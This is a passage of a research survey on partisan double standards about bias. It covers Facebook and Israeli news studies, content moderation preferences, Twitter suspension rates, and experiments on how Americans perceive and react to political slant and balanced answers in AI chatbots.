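| Would call it political bias against conservatives | 65.4% (56.4 to 74.5) | 92.2% (84.7 to 99.6) |
| Of those, want Facebook to change how it selects news | 75.7% (65.6 to 85.8) | 91.5% (83.4 to 99.6) |
| Of those, average rating of how serious it was (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 5.2 |

Most liberals recognised a bias that would have helped their own side. One reason is probably that the question described an obvious bias, with staff picking out one side's stories and hiding them. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that when a bias is this clear, most people on every side see it, including those who gain from it. People also tend to endorse neutrality in general. In a poll the article cites, clear majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats wanted electoral districts drawn without partisan bias, even if such bias would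 win their party more seats. Many disputes about AI are less clear, because people must first decide whether a model's answers are slanted at all, and they may agree less about that.

Among people who called Facebook's conduct bias, conservatives were still 16 percentage points more likely than liberals to want a change. The sample was small, and the figures are compatible with a gap of about 3 to 29 points. Among liberals and conservatives who saw no bias, 22% (9.1 to 34.8) wanted a change.

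Most of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives was over whether the conduct counted as bias, even though everyone was supposing the same facts. About 50% of all liberals saw bias and also wanted Facebook to change, compared with 84% of all conservatives. If the liberals who saw bias had wanted a change as often as the conservatives who saw it, this 35-point gap would have shrunk only to about 25 points.

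The survey could not show that either side had a double standard, because nobody had accused Facebook of hiding liberal news. Conservatives might have been just as strict, and liberals just as lenient, if the accusation had been about liberal news.

### The same test with the victim reversed

Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan addressed this problem in an experiment in Israel, also in May 2016. They randomly gave 344 people one of two news articles about a speech by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who led the right-wing Likud party. One article favoured him and the other was against him. Participants imagined they were the editor and chose whether to approve the article or demand a correction before publication.

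| Share demanding a correction | Article favours Netanyahu | Article is against Netanyahu |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters | 30.6% | 25.0% |
| Right-wing voters | 13.2% | 54.6% |

For each article, the side it hurt was more likely to demand a correction. If right-wing voters had been stricter overall, they would have demanded more corrections to both articles. An article against a person's own side raised demands for correction by about 24 points, averaged over the two camps.

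The change was much larger among right-wing voters (41 points) than among left-wing voters (6 points), but this is weak evidence that the right was more hypocritical. Participants thought the article against Netanyahu was further from neutral than the one that favoured him, so everyone had more reason to complain about it. That would increase the change on the right and reduce it on the left.

Participants who saw bias in favour of their own side demanded a correction about as often as those who saw none (15.8% and 12.5%), while 50.5% of those who saw bias against their side demanded one. An earlier survey of 346 Israelis, about a different article on Netanyahu, had a similar result once Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accounted for how strong a bias each person saw. The Israeli participants apparently cared little about neutrality for its own sake. In the Facebook survey, by contrast, three-quarters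 of the American liberals who saw a bias in their favour wanted to end it. A question about a large company caught being biased may have prompted more principled answers than one about editing a single article, or the participants may just have wanted to sound fair about a hypothetical case.

People might also exaggerate their complaints to help their side. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan estimated that about 65% of the effect of reading a hostile article came from people perceiving it as biased against them. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits sincere reactions better than tactical ones, though the researchers could not rule out tactics. If the reactions are sincere, people with a double standard may not know they have one. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest asking partisans how serious they would consider the bias if it had gone the other way, but did not test whether this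 helps.

All three samples were online volunteers rather than a cross-section of the public, and all three cases concerned news. But a double standard of this kind appears in two countries, and on many other topics in the American experiments that Ditto and colleagues collected.

### AI looks fairer when it threatens the other side's policy

People also seem to judge the impartiality of AI by what it might do for them. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, studied attitudes to AI that advises on public policy. Liberals accepted such AI more, and thought it more impartial, when the policy under review leaned conservative, and conservatives did the same when the policy leaned liberal. Cornil and colleagues conclude that each side likes AI when it could disrupt a status quo the other side prefers, and that neither is simply for or against it.

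It makes sense to want a new adviser when you dislike the current policy. It is harder to justify rating software as more impartial when it reviews an opponent's policy, because the same kind of software doesn't become more neutral in that case. The pattern did not extend to human advisers such as academics or consultants, according to a talk abstract for *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*. Perhaps people already have firm ideas about academics' politics, while AI is still unfamiliar enough that they see what they hope for in it.

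If so, a government that hands a disputed decision to AI should not read too much into early praise. The praise may come mostly from people who expect the AI to overturn a policy they dislike, and it could disappear if the AI endorses that policy.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, found something similar when they varied what people read about the person in power. In the summer of 2024 they asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the base interest rate, a job that belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed its then chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell participants that a president of either party had appointed him. Participants were more supportive of handing the decision to AI when they read that the appointing president came from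 the other party. The researchers estimate that support rose by more than 45% among people whose view of Powell's partisanship changed because of this information.

The AI and Powell were the same in both versions. The thought of an opponent in charge made AI more attractive, so support for automated decisions may partly reflect opposition to whoever makes them now. If so, the effect would reverse after an election.

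Attitudes other than party loyalty can also affect such judgements. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered studies in Germany, covering AI in municipal services, self-driving cars and software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. In all three areas, people's feelings about AI led to substantial motivated reasoning, while their views on regulation did so only in some cases. The same kind of reasoning can therefore occur outside the United States, though not necessarily along party lines.

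### Party cues and beliefs about biased algorithms

Few users can check whether a platform's algorithm favours one party's news. Many will rely on party cues, which are information about which party or politician supports, opposes or is harmed by something. For example, some American policymakers had claimed that platforms skewed the news against them. *Polarized platforms?* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2023, *New Media & Society*) used a nationally representative survey experiment to test whether such cues could shape what voters believed about the algorithms.

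Cues linked to their own party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to perceive algorithmic news bias. Cues linked to the other party affected only Democrats.

The asymmetry has several possible explanations. Republicans may have heard so many complaints about platforms that a cue from the other side added nothing, or they may have ignored Democrats on this subject in particular. Democrats may have had less settled opinions and so reacted to whatever they heard. The result does not show that Democrats are more partisan in general. Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments and found that the two sides were about equally biased on average, though either side could still be more biased on a single topic.

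In this experiment, what people heard about the parties changed their beliefs about bias, even though the news they received stayed the same. A company might therefore successfully correct its algorithm without changing public opinion if politicians kept accusing it of bias.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased against them

A preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, run from December 2025 to January 2026, tested how such accusations affect a chatbot's influence. Participants held at least one economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control increases the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model) in a three-round conversation. The researchers had instructed the model to argue persuasively for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

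Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The first gave no information. The second was a general notice about bias that mentioned neither party. It explained that AI companies use various techniques to reduce bias but that some limitations remain, and advised readers to treat the answers as helpful rather than definitive. On the third, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned liberal, and Democrats that it leaned conservative, with a warning that its answers might lean the same way.

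The fourth screen strengthened the warning with true information about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House.

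After the conversation, the researchers measured how strongly participants still held the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 (they had switched to the economists' view) to 4. The table compares each group with the people who received no information. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Screen before the conversation | Extra agreement with the mistaken belief | 95% interval |
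|---|---|---|
| General notice about bias | 0.03 | -0.15 to 0.20 |
| Warning of bias against own party | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Stronger warning, with information about Altman | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.51 |

The stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. The share of participants who gave up the mistaken belief altogether fell from 34.4% without any information to 22.1% with the stronger warning. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and judged that warned participants argued back more and were more dismissive. The details about Altman had little clear effect of their own, since the difference between the two warnings was only 0.07 points.

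Some of this caution was reasonable, because a source that is biased against you deserves more scrutiny. The Republican version was also more plausible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) found that GPT's default answers lean liberal, and Harrison (2025) reported that users from both parties perceive a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots.

A double standard is also harder to identify because nobody in the experiment was told that ChatGPT was biased in favour of their own party. If that warning had reduced persuasion just as much, participants would have been reacting to bias in general. If it had made no difference, or had made ChatGPT more persuasive, the case for a double standard would be much stronger.

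### When a company says it is correcting bias

The general notice is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a public announcement of debiasing. It said that companies try to reduce bias but don't fully succeed, and it had no detectable effect on persuasion. Both partisan warnings significantly reduced persuasion compared with both the notice and no information.

A lab might find this somewhat encouraging, because admitting that its model is imperfect did not noticeably weaken the model's influence. But the notice, which promised to reduce bias, did not noticeably strengthen that influence either. The interval also includes a loss of 0.20 points, more than half the effect of the stronger warning. The mention of corrections may have reassured people while the advice to be careful made them warier, so that the two effects cancelled out.

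The notice was also much vaguer than many real announcements would be, because it did not name the bias, describe the correction or mention who might gain. The direction of Google's adjustment to Gemini was visible in the pictures. If a company announced that it had made its chatbot less liberal, Democrats and Republicans would know which of them stood to benefit, and the Israeli results suggest that they would then disagree about whether the original slant had needed correcting. None of these experiments tested an announcement like that.

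A warning can also have a large effect without naming a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning, with or without extra detail, cut the change in participants' views by about 48% (95% interval 37 to 60).

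In one of the experiments, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which position the chatbot would argue for. They found no significant difference between this warning and the general one. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI; the estimated fall was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale.

The contrast with the notice about bias may come from the kind of fault each message described. The notice described bias that remained after companies had tried to be fair, while Orchinik and Rand warned that someone might be using the chatbot to manipulate its users. People may forgive an honest failure more easily than a hidden purpose. But the conversations also differed. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued about contested questions such as housing policy and family values, usually against the participant's existing view, whereas ChatGPT in the economics experiment corrected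 what most economists see as mistakes. Only an experiment that tested both messages with the same conversation could show which difference mattered.

If intentions do matter this much, a company will find it hard to defend debiasing its model. Opponents can say the change serves a hidden purpose, as conservatives did with Gemini, and the company can't answer that it was an accident, because debiasing is deliberate by definition.

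### People still learn from chatbots on the other side

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested chatbots with opposite political slants and found that partisanship did not stop people from accepting corrections. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, checked them with a chatbot and rated them again. The researchers instructed one chatbot to reflect left-leaning views and search only left-leaning news sites, and gave the other equivalent instructions for the right. They did not label the chatbots as liberal or conservative, but they listed examples of each one's sources, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, and coloured the citations blue or red.

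Participants trusted true headlines more and false ones less after using either chatbot, even one whose politics they opposed. The chatbot's politics did not affect how much it reduced trust in false headlines. For true headlines, its politics mattered only when the headline was politically distant from the participant. In those cases, a chatbot that also seemed distant raised trust less than a moderate one did. Participants also followed the chatbots when the fact-checks were wrong.

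In another experiment, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from ordinary ChatGPT, a version with a liberal bias or a version with a conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version moved towards its slant, compared with those who used the ordinary one.

A chatbot's slant can therefore influence people who would object to it in principle, but an explicit warning makes them resist it. The warnings in the economics experiment told people that the chatbot leaned against their party, while He and colleagues left participants to work out the politics from a list of sources. This could explain why partisanship mattered more in the economics experiment, although the tasks also differed. Checking a headline gives people a verdict and links to evidence, which many may find useful even from a source they dislike.

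### Trusting a system and trusting the people who oversee it

Most of these studies measure whether people believe a chatbot, want an algorithm changed or would let AI make a decision. Those are reactions to a system, which can differ from trust in its overseers. Someone may distrust ChatGPT but trust an independent body that audits it, or use ChatGPT every day and still think its auditors are political appointees with an agenda.

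*Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* reports that users were less likely to consult and rely on an AI system when they saw its developers' politics as different from their own. Users' beliefs about the system's accuracy did not explain this, so the researchers attribute it to users' preference for their own political group. Publishing better accuracy figures would therefore not be enough for a developer to win these users back. The finding may not apply to overseers, though, because they judge a system and can require changes rather than build it.

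In their interest-rate experiment, DiGiuseppe and colleagues varied which party had appointed an official with authority, but they asked whether AI should take over the official's job. A person can want to replace the head of the central bank and still accept that the interest rates the bank sets are binding. Participants in the Facebook survey judged whether the company should change its news selection, but not who should have the power to make it do so.

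Researchers could measure whether people see an overseer as legitimate by describing an audit that finds political slant in a chatbot and orders the company to correct it. They would randomly vary which party the slant hurt and which party appointed the auditor, while keeping the auditor's methods and the size of the slant the same. Participants would say whether they agreed with the order. Those who disagreed would also say whether the company should obey it anyway and whether the auditor should keep its powers. Partisans who rejected an order to correct slant that favoured their side, but still wanted the company to obey it, would have a double standard about bias while accepting the auditor's authority.

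## Why do the parties disagree about removing false content?

Democrats are much more willing than Republicans to have platforms remove false posts, including posts that help Democrats. American partisans are also slightly more willing to remove falsehoods that hurt their own party than ones that help it, but this double standard explains only a small part of their disagreement over content moderation. The disagreement has already halted one attempt at government oversight. In 2022 the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board in the Department of Homeland Security, and paused it three weeks later after Republicans objected.

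### Three possible causes

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) sets out three explanations. A "fact gap" means that partisans disagree about which posts are false, so a Republican who thinks a story is true has no reason to want it removed. "Party promotion" means that people want a post to stay up because it helps their own side, even though they know it is false. A "preference gap" means that partisans disagree about whether platforms should remove false posts at all, even when they agree that a post is false and don't care whom it helps.

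The reason for the disagreement matters to anyone who designs a moderation policy. If the parties disagree about which content is false, more convincing fact-checks could narrow the gap. But they would not persuade someone who accepts the fact-check and still regards removal as censorship to support removal.

In the summer of 2021, Appel and colleagues showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each, from a set of 18 that the fact-checking site Snopes had labelled false. One headline suited the participant's own party and the other suited the opposing party. A headline that suited Republicans, for instance, claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. To close the fact gap as far as possible, the researchers told participants that independent fact-checkers had established that each headline was false.

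| Probability of saying yes | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove the false headline | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| I would report it as harmful | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Removing it would be censorship | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Party promotion would make people more lenient towards headlines that suited their own side. Republicans were equally unwilling to remove headlines that suited either side. Democrats were somewhat more lenient towards their own side's headlines, with a 0.64 probability of favouring removal, against 0.75 for headlines that suited Republicans. But Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to favour removing headlines that suited Democrats (0.64 against 0.34), whereas party promotion predicts they would be less likely to. Neither party's view of what counts as censorship depended on which side the headline helped.

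The fact gap did not disappear, because participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. Democrats believed 11% of the headlines that suited Republicans and 25% of those that suited Democrats. Republicans believed 32% of the first kind and 21% of the second. Averaged over both kinds, Republicans believed about 8.5 percentage points more than Democrats did. Even if everyone who thought a headline false wanted it removed and nobody who thought it accurate wanted that, this difference in belief would produce a gap of only 8.5 points in support for removal, compared with the actual gap of 35.

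Appel and colleagues also checked the fact gap in three ways. The preference gap was unchanged among participants who judged a headline inaccurate, and it remained when the researchers kept only the eight headlines that both parties considered false to a similar degree. The third check was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here belief in the headline. About 62% of Democrats' reluctance to remove headlines that suited them came from being more inclined to believe them, which left roughly 4 points of party promotion. Belief accounted for only a small part of the preference gap.

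The mediation estimates are reliable only if no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed, which is hard to guarantee. The headlines also attacked the other party's politicians, and falsehoods that flatter one's own party might produce different results. Finding a "preference gap" also doesn't explain why Republicans prefer to leave false posts up. They may value free speech more, may have adopted party leaders' view that removal is censorship, or may expect moderators to target people like them. Appel and colleagues raise all three possibilities but could not separate them.

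### More serious falsehoods

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked about falsehoods that could do much more damage than a false story about Biden's mask. In late 2021 they ran a conjoint experiment in which 2,564 Americans each judged 16 invented cases of a user posting misinformation about the 2020 election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change.

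The researchers randomly varied seven features of each case: the topic, the kind of person who posted, that person's party, the number of followers, whether the posts were completely false or misleading, whether the user had done this before, and what happened as a result. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to do nothing to the account, issue a warning, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely.

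| Topic | Chose to remove the posts | Chose to suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Antivaccination claims | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

Topic had the largest effect on removal. Replacing climate change denial with Holocaust denial raised the probability of removal by 13 percentage points. Severe consequences raised it by 9 points compared with none, and a repeated offence by 4 points compared with a first one. Both had larger effects on suspension, raising its probability by 19 and 17 points respectively. In the election cases, severe consequences meant a violent demonstration in which five people died. A peaceful demonstration made no difference to either decision.

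Democrats and Republicans were no harsher on accounts that supported the other party than on accounts that supported their own, which agrees with Appel and colleagues' finding that party promotion is weak. Most of the other features also affected both parties in much the same way, but Republicans were less willing to remove posts overall. Only a small minority of Democrats would leave the posts up, while Republicans were almost evenly split on three of the topics and most would leave up climate change denial.

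Republicans in Kozyreva and colleagues' experiment seemed more willing to remove content than those in Appel and colleagues' study, though the comparison is rough because the samples and questions differed. One plausible reason is that Kozyreva and colleagues often described serious consequences. A policy limited to severe harm and repeat offenders might therefore face less Republican opposition than one that covers every false headline.

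One possible explanation for the party difference is that Democrats and Republicans disagree about the facts. Asked afterwards, 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump. For the claim that approved COVID-19 vaccines can cause infertility, the figures were 75% and 50%. People who held accurate beliefs about a topic were also much more likely to remove misinformation about it.

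The Holocaust cases are the most useful test of whether factual disagreement explains the partisan gap, because the parties agreed on the facts. Only about 5% of participants, whatever their politics, rejected the statement that six million Jews died. Holocaust denial was also the only topic on which most Republicans chose removal, but they were still less likely than Democrats to choose it. Appel and colleagues put the difference at 30%. On the other topics, Kozyreva and colleagues compared only participants with accurate beliefs and again found Republicans less willing to act. Beliefs were not randomly assigned, so these comparisons can't show exactly how much beliefs matter, but a large gap remains that factual disagreement does not explain.

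The remaining gap is more consistent with participants' stated priorities. When they had to choose, 64% of Republicans put protecting free expression first, and 66% of Democrats put preventing disinformation first.

### How fixed are these preferences?

Recent surveys show opinion moving fairly quickly, whereas a difference in basic values should change slowly. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reported the views of 5,123 American adults in February and March 2025. By then Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had announced the end of its fact-checking programme, and President Trump had signed an order against what it called federal censorship. Each party's figures below include people who lean towards it.

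| Share who want restrictions on false information online, even if they limit freedom of information | Democrats, 2023 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2023 | Republicans, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the US government | 70% | 58% | 39% | 43% |
| By technology companies | 81% | 73% | about 47% | 47% |

In Pew's four surveys since 2018, Democrats' support for government restrictions was highest while Biden was president and lowest while Trump was. Republican support fell after Biden took office. Someone who wants falsehoods removed may reasonably hesitate when a political opponent will decide what is false. Napolitan News Service (2026) found the same concern in a May poll of voters, in which 89% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans worried about government efforts to restrict free speech. In the same poll, 88% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans worried about people using free speech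 to spread disinformation.

The parties have moved closer on general principles as well. *Free Speech Online* (Goldberg, 2026) compared YouGov surveys from 2022 and 2025. The share who said speech on the internet should be uncensored fell from 67% to 57% among Republicans and rose from 31% to 41% among Democrats. The share who agreed that free speech does not oblige platforms to amplify everyone's views rose from 49% to 60% among Republicans and barely changed among Democrats, from 73% to 72%.

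This leaves room for compromise on measures milder than removal, such as showing a false post to fewer people. Appel and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether the parties agree on these measures. But people could agree that a platform may do this without trusting the platform. In a June 2026 survey, 69% of Americans said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*).

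Some of the disagreement also rests on a misunderstanding of the law. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech and does not require a private platform to host anyone. Fewer than half of Americans knew this in surveys that Goldberg reviewed. In both parties, people who knew more about the amendment's limits were less likely to want its protections extended to social media companies. But the gaps in knowledge appeared across the political spectrum, so they probably explain little of the difference between the parties.

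Older research also suggests that party leaders' positions matter. About fifteen years before Appel and colleagues' study, psychologists found that Democrats had a stronger preference than Republicans for protecting free speech. Republican politicians have since made online censorship a prominent complaint. If voters took their view from party leaders, the preference gap could shrink or reverse when those leaders change their positions.

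Evidence from Germany offers limited support for this explanation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say that digital content is less politicised in Germany than in the United States, but the German Greens have campaigned for strong rules on misinformation and hate speech. In the researchers' survey on AI, Green supporters rated safety as more important than other Germans did. However, Green supporters may have chosen a party that already shared their views, and the question concerned what AI systems produce rather than what users post.

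Kozyreva and colleagues also warn that Americans support free expression more strongly than people in other countries do. The size of the American party gap may therefore be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, even where parties disagree about moderation.

### How a neutral rule can punish one side more

Republican distrust of moderation has a factual basis, since platforms have sanctioned conservatives more often. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study in *Nature* of 9,000 Twitter users who posted about the 2020 presidential election. Half had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

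The groups had also differed before the election, when users in the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers measured quality by having eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites for trustworthiness. Because critics might suspect the fact-checkers of liberal bias, the researchers also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. Both sets of ratings gave the same result.

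The suspension figures alone can't show bias. For example, a hypothetical platform has 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning accounts, and it suspends anyone who repeatedly shares links to sites on a list of unreliable sources.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform A:** accounts that broke the rule | 40 | 160 |
| **Platform A:** accounts suspended | 20 | 80 |
| **Platform A:** share of rule-breakers suspended | 50% | 50% |
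| **Platform B:** accounts that broke the rule | 40 | 80 |
| **Platform B:** accounts suspended | 20 | 80 |
| **Platform B:** share of rule-breakers suspended | 50% | 100% |

Platforms A and B both suspend 2% of left-leaning accounts and 8% of right-leaning ones. Platform A treats all rule-breakers alike, so its fourfold gap comes entirely from right-leaning accounts breaking the rules more often. Platform B suspends every right-leaning offender but only half of the left-leaning ones. An investigator has to compare accounts that broke the same rule to tell the two platforms apart. Equal suspension totals would not prove neutrality either, because Platform A could reach them only by letting off more right-leaning offenders or suspending more left-leaning accounts.

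Twitter's real figures are therefore compatible with a neutral policy but do not prove that it had one. Twitter also suspended accounts for reasons unrelated to the quality of news, so the fourfold difference in links and the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions could be similar partly by coincidence. David Rand, a co-author, accepted that the users were not representative of Americans and that the main data came from one period. He added that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

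Similar patterns appeared in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included 16 countries. In Britain and Germany, for example, conservative political elites shared links to lower-quality sources than liberal elites did, so a neutral rule could produce unequal sanctions there too. The gap in the United States doesn't depend on professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that X's Community Notes, which need approval from users who usually disagree with each other, flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

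A platform can enforce its rules evenly and still favour one side through its choice of rules. Kozyreva and colleagues took their four topics from falsehoods that major platforms already had policies on, and Republicans were more often wrong about the facts on three of them. They point out that people in both parties also believe false claims that those policies did not explicitly cover, such as that genetically modified organisms are dangerous. A platform that polices more of the claims Republicans believe will sanction more Republicans, even if every moderator is fair. The platform may have a good reason for its choice, such as the harm that each falsehood does, but it has to give that reason separately.

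### Do the two sides swap arguments?

The dispute over suspensions resembles the one over hiring software, with the political sides reversed. In 2024 JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, treated unequal moderation as a sign of political bias, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Defenders of the platforms answer that everyone faced the same rule and some people broke it more often. An employer makes much the same defence when it says that every applicant faced the same cutoff and one group had fewer qualified candidates. In hiring, conservatives are usually more receptive to that defence, while liberals more often point to the unequal results.

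The evidence for this reversal among ordinary voters is fairly good for algorithms but weaker for moderation. In Mourali and colleagues' experiments on algorithms, Democrats mostly chose equal impact and Republicans mostly chose equal treatment. In the moderation experiments, participants were not asked whether unequal suspension rates are unfair. Appel and colleagues' participants judged single headlines, and Republicans were just as opposed to removing the ones that hurt their own party. This looks more like a general objection to removal than a complaint about unequal results.

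Unequal results might still matter indirectly. Republicans tend to believe that major technology companies favour liberals, according to *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities Buttresses an Executive Order*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Years of hearing about suspended conservatives could have turned some Republicans against moderation in general. But none of these studies asked the same people about both hiring and moderation, so they can't show how many switch principles between the two.

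Someone who appears to switch standards may also be consistent. Unequal results can be evidence of disparate treatment, or they can be the wrong itself, as in disparate-impact law. A conservative who says that moderators deliberately target conservatives is alleging disparate treatment, and can do so without accepting that employers should be liable for unintended gaps. But supporting that allegation requires comparing people who behaved alike. A conservative who demands this comparison before blaming an employer, but treats the raw suspension figures as proof against Twitter, is applying two standards.

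In their defense, liberals can point out that people choose what to post but not their race, and that American law gives race special protection because of past discrimination. This answers part of the charge, but it does not explain why an employer should have to justify a rule with unequal results while a platform should not. Applying the disparate-impact test to a platform would mean asking whether the falsehoods it bans are the ones that cause harm, and whether a warning label would work as well as a suspension.

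The four-fifths guideline for hiring doesn't apply to platforms, but it can be adapted to Twitter by treating users who kept their accounts as "selected". About 80.4% of the Trump group and 95.5% of the Biden group kept their accounts, an impact ratio of 0.84, just above the 0.8 threshold. A critic can therefore truthfully say that Trump supporters lost their accounts 4.4 times as often, even though the gap would pass a common test for hiring tools, as a defender could point out.

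## Do neutrality fixes for chatbots satisfy both parties?

Unlike the content that platforms moderate, a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so the company can reword them instead of removing them. Americans on both sides of an issue generally approve of answers that give each side's arguments, and making a left-leaning model more balanced pleases conservatives more than it annoys liberals. It is less clear whether people who like the answers also accept the company as the judge of what is balanced.

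### How readers rated 24 models

Perceived slant is the political leaning that readers, rather than researchers, see in an answer. To measure it, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions in 2025. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models and collected 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

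Readers compared two answers to the same question. Grimmer said in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats.

A model can lean the same way on almost every topic even though many readers see no slant in a typical answer. OpenAI's o3 scored -0.17, and readers saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and neutral on three. As a simplified illustration, if each rating counted as -1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for none and +1 for a Republican slant, that score could mean that 30% of readers saw a Democratic slant, 13% a Republican one and 57% none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored -0.02, with six topics leaning Democratic, three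 leaning Republican and 21 neutral.

The parties agreed more than the hostile media effect would suggest. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. Many Democrats thus acknowledged a slant in their own favour, as most liberals did when they imagined that the allegations against Facebook were true.

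Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that readers were mistaking plain facts for left-wing opinions, because most of the questions were about values. One was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning.

Hall reported a second round of ratings in *AI's Political Architecture*, covering major models released by late summer 2025. Readers now rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning. In the first round, they had rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's as second. Gemini was again close to neutral. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of them.

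The order may have changed because the models changed. OpenAI had by then replaced o3 with GPT-5, which it found less biased in its own tests. The first ranking also averaged all of each company's models, whereas the second compared individual models. Grok could therefore have moved from second place to first without becoming more left-wing.

### What balanced answers gain and lose

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Readers found them less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

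Democrats had less to gain because they had seen less slant, but there is little sign that they resented the change. In the second round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted highest for quality, above answers that favoured their own side.

Stray measured more directly what each side loses. 7,434 Americans gave their positions on four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control, and rated one AI answer on each issue without knowing which model wrote it. The prompts came from Reddit posts. Some answers were the models' defaults, some argued for one side only, and others were "balanced", with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

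| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative arguments only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal arguments only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

If OpenAI replaced its default answers with balanced ones, approval would rise by 0.08 among conservatives and fall by 0.03 among liberals. Each group's approval of a balanced answer would be only 0.06 lower than its approval of one entirely in favor of its own view.

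The gap in approval between the two sides was about the same for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the default answers less. Stray's definition of neutrality therefore considers how much each side approves of an answer as well as the gap between them. It first selects the answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, a set economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one in that set with the smallest approval gap. GPT's balanced answer was in the set on 17 of the 20 issues and met the full definition on 12. Grok's default answer was in the set on only one.

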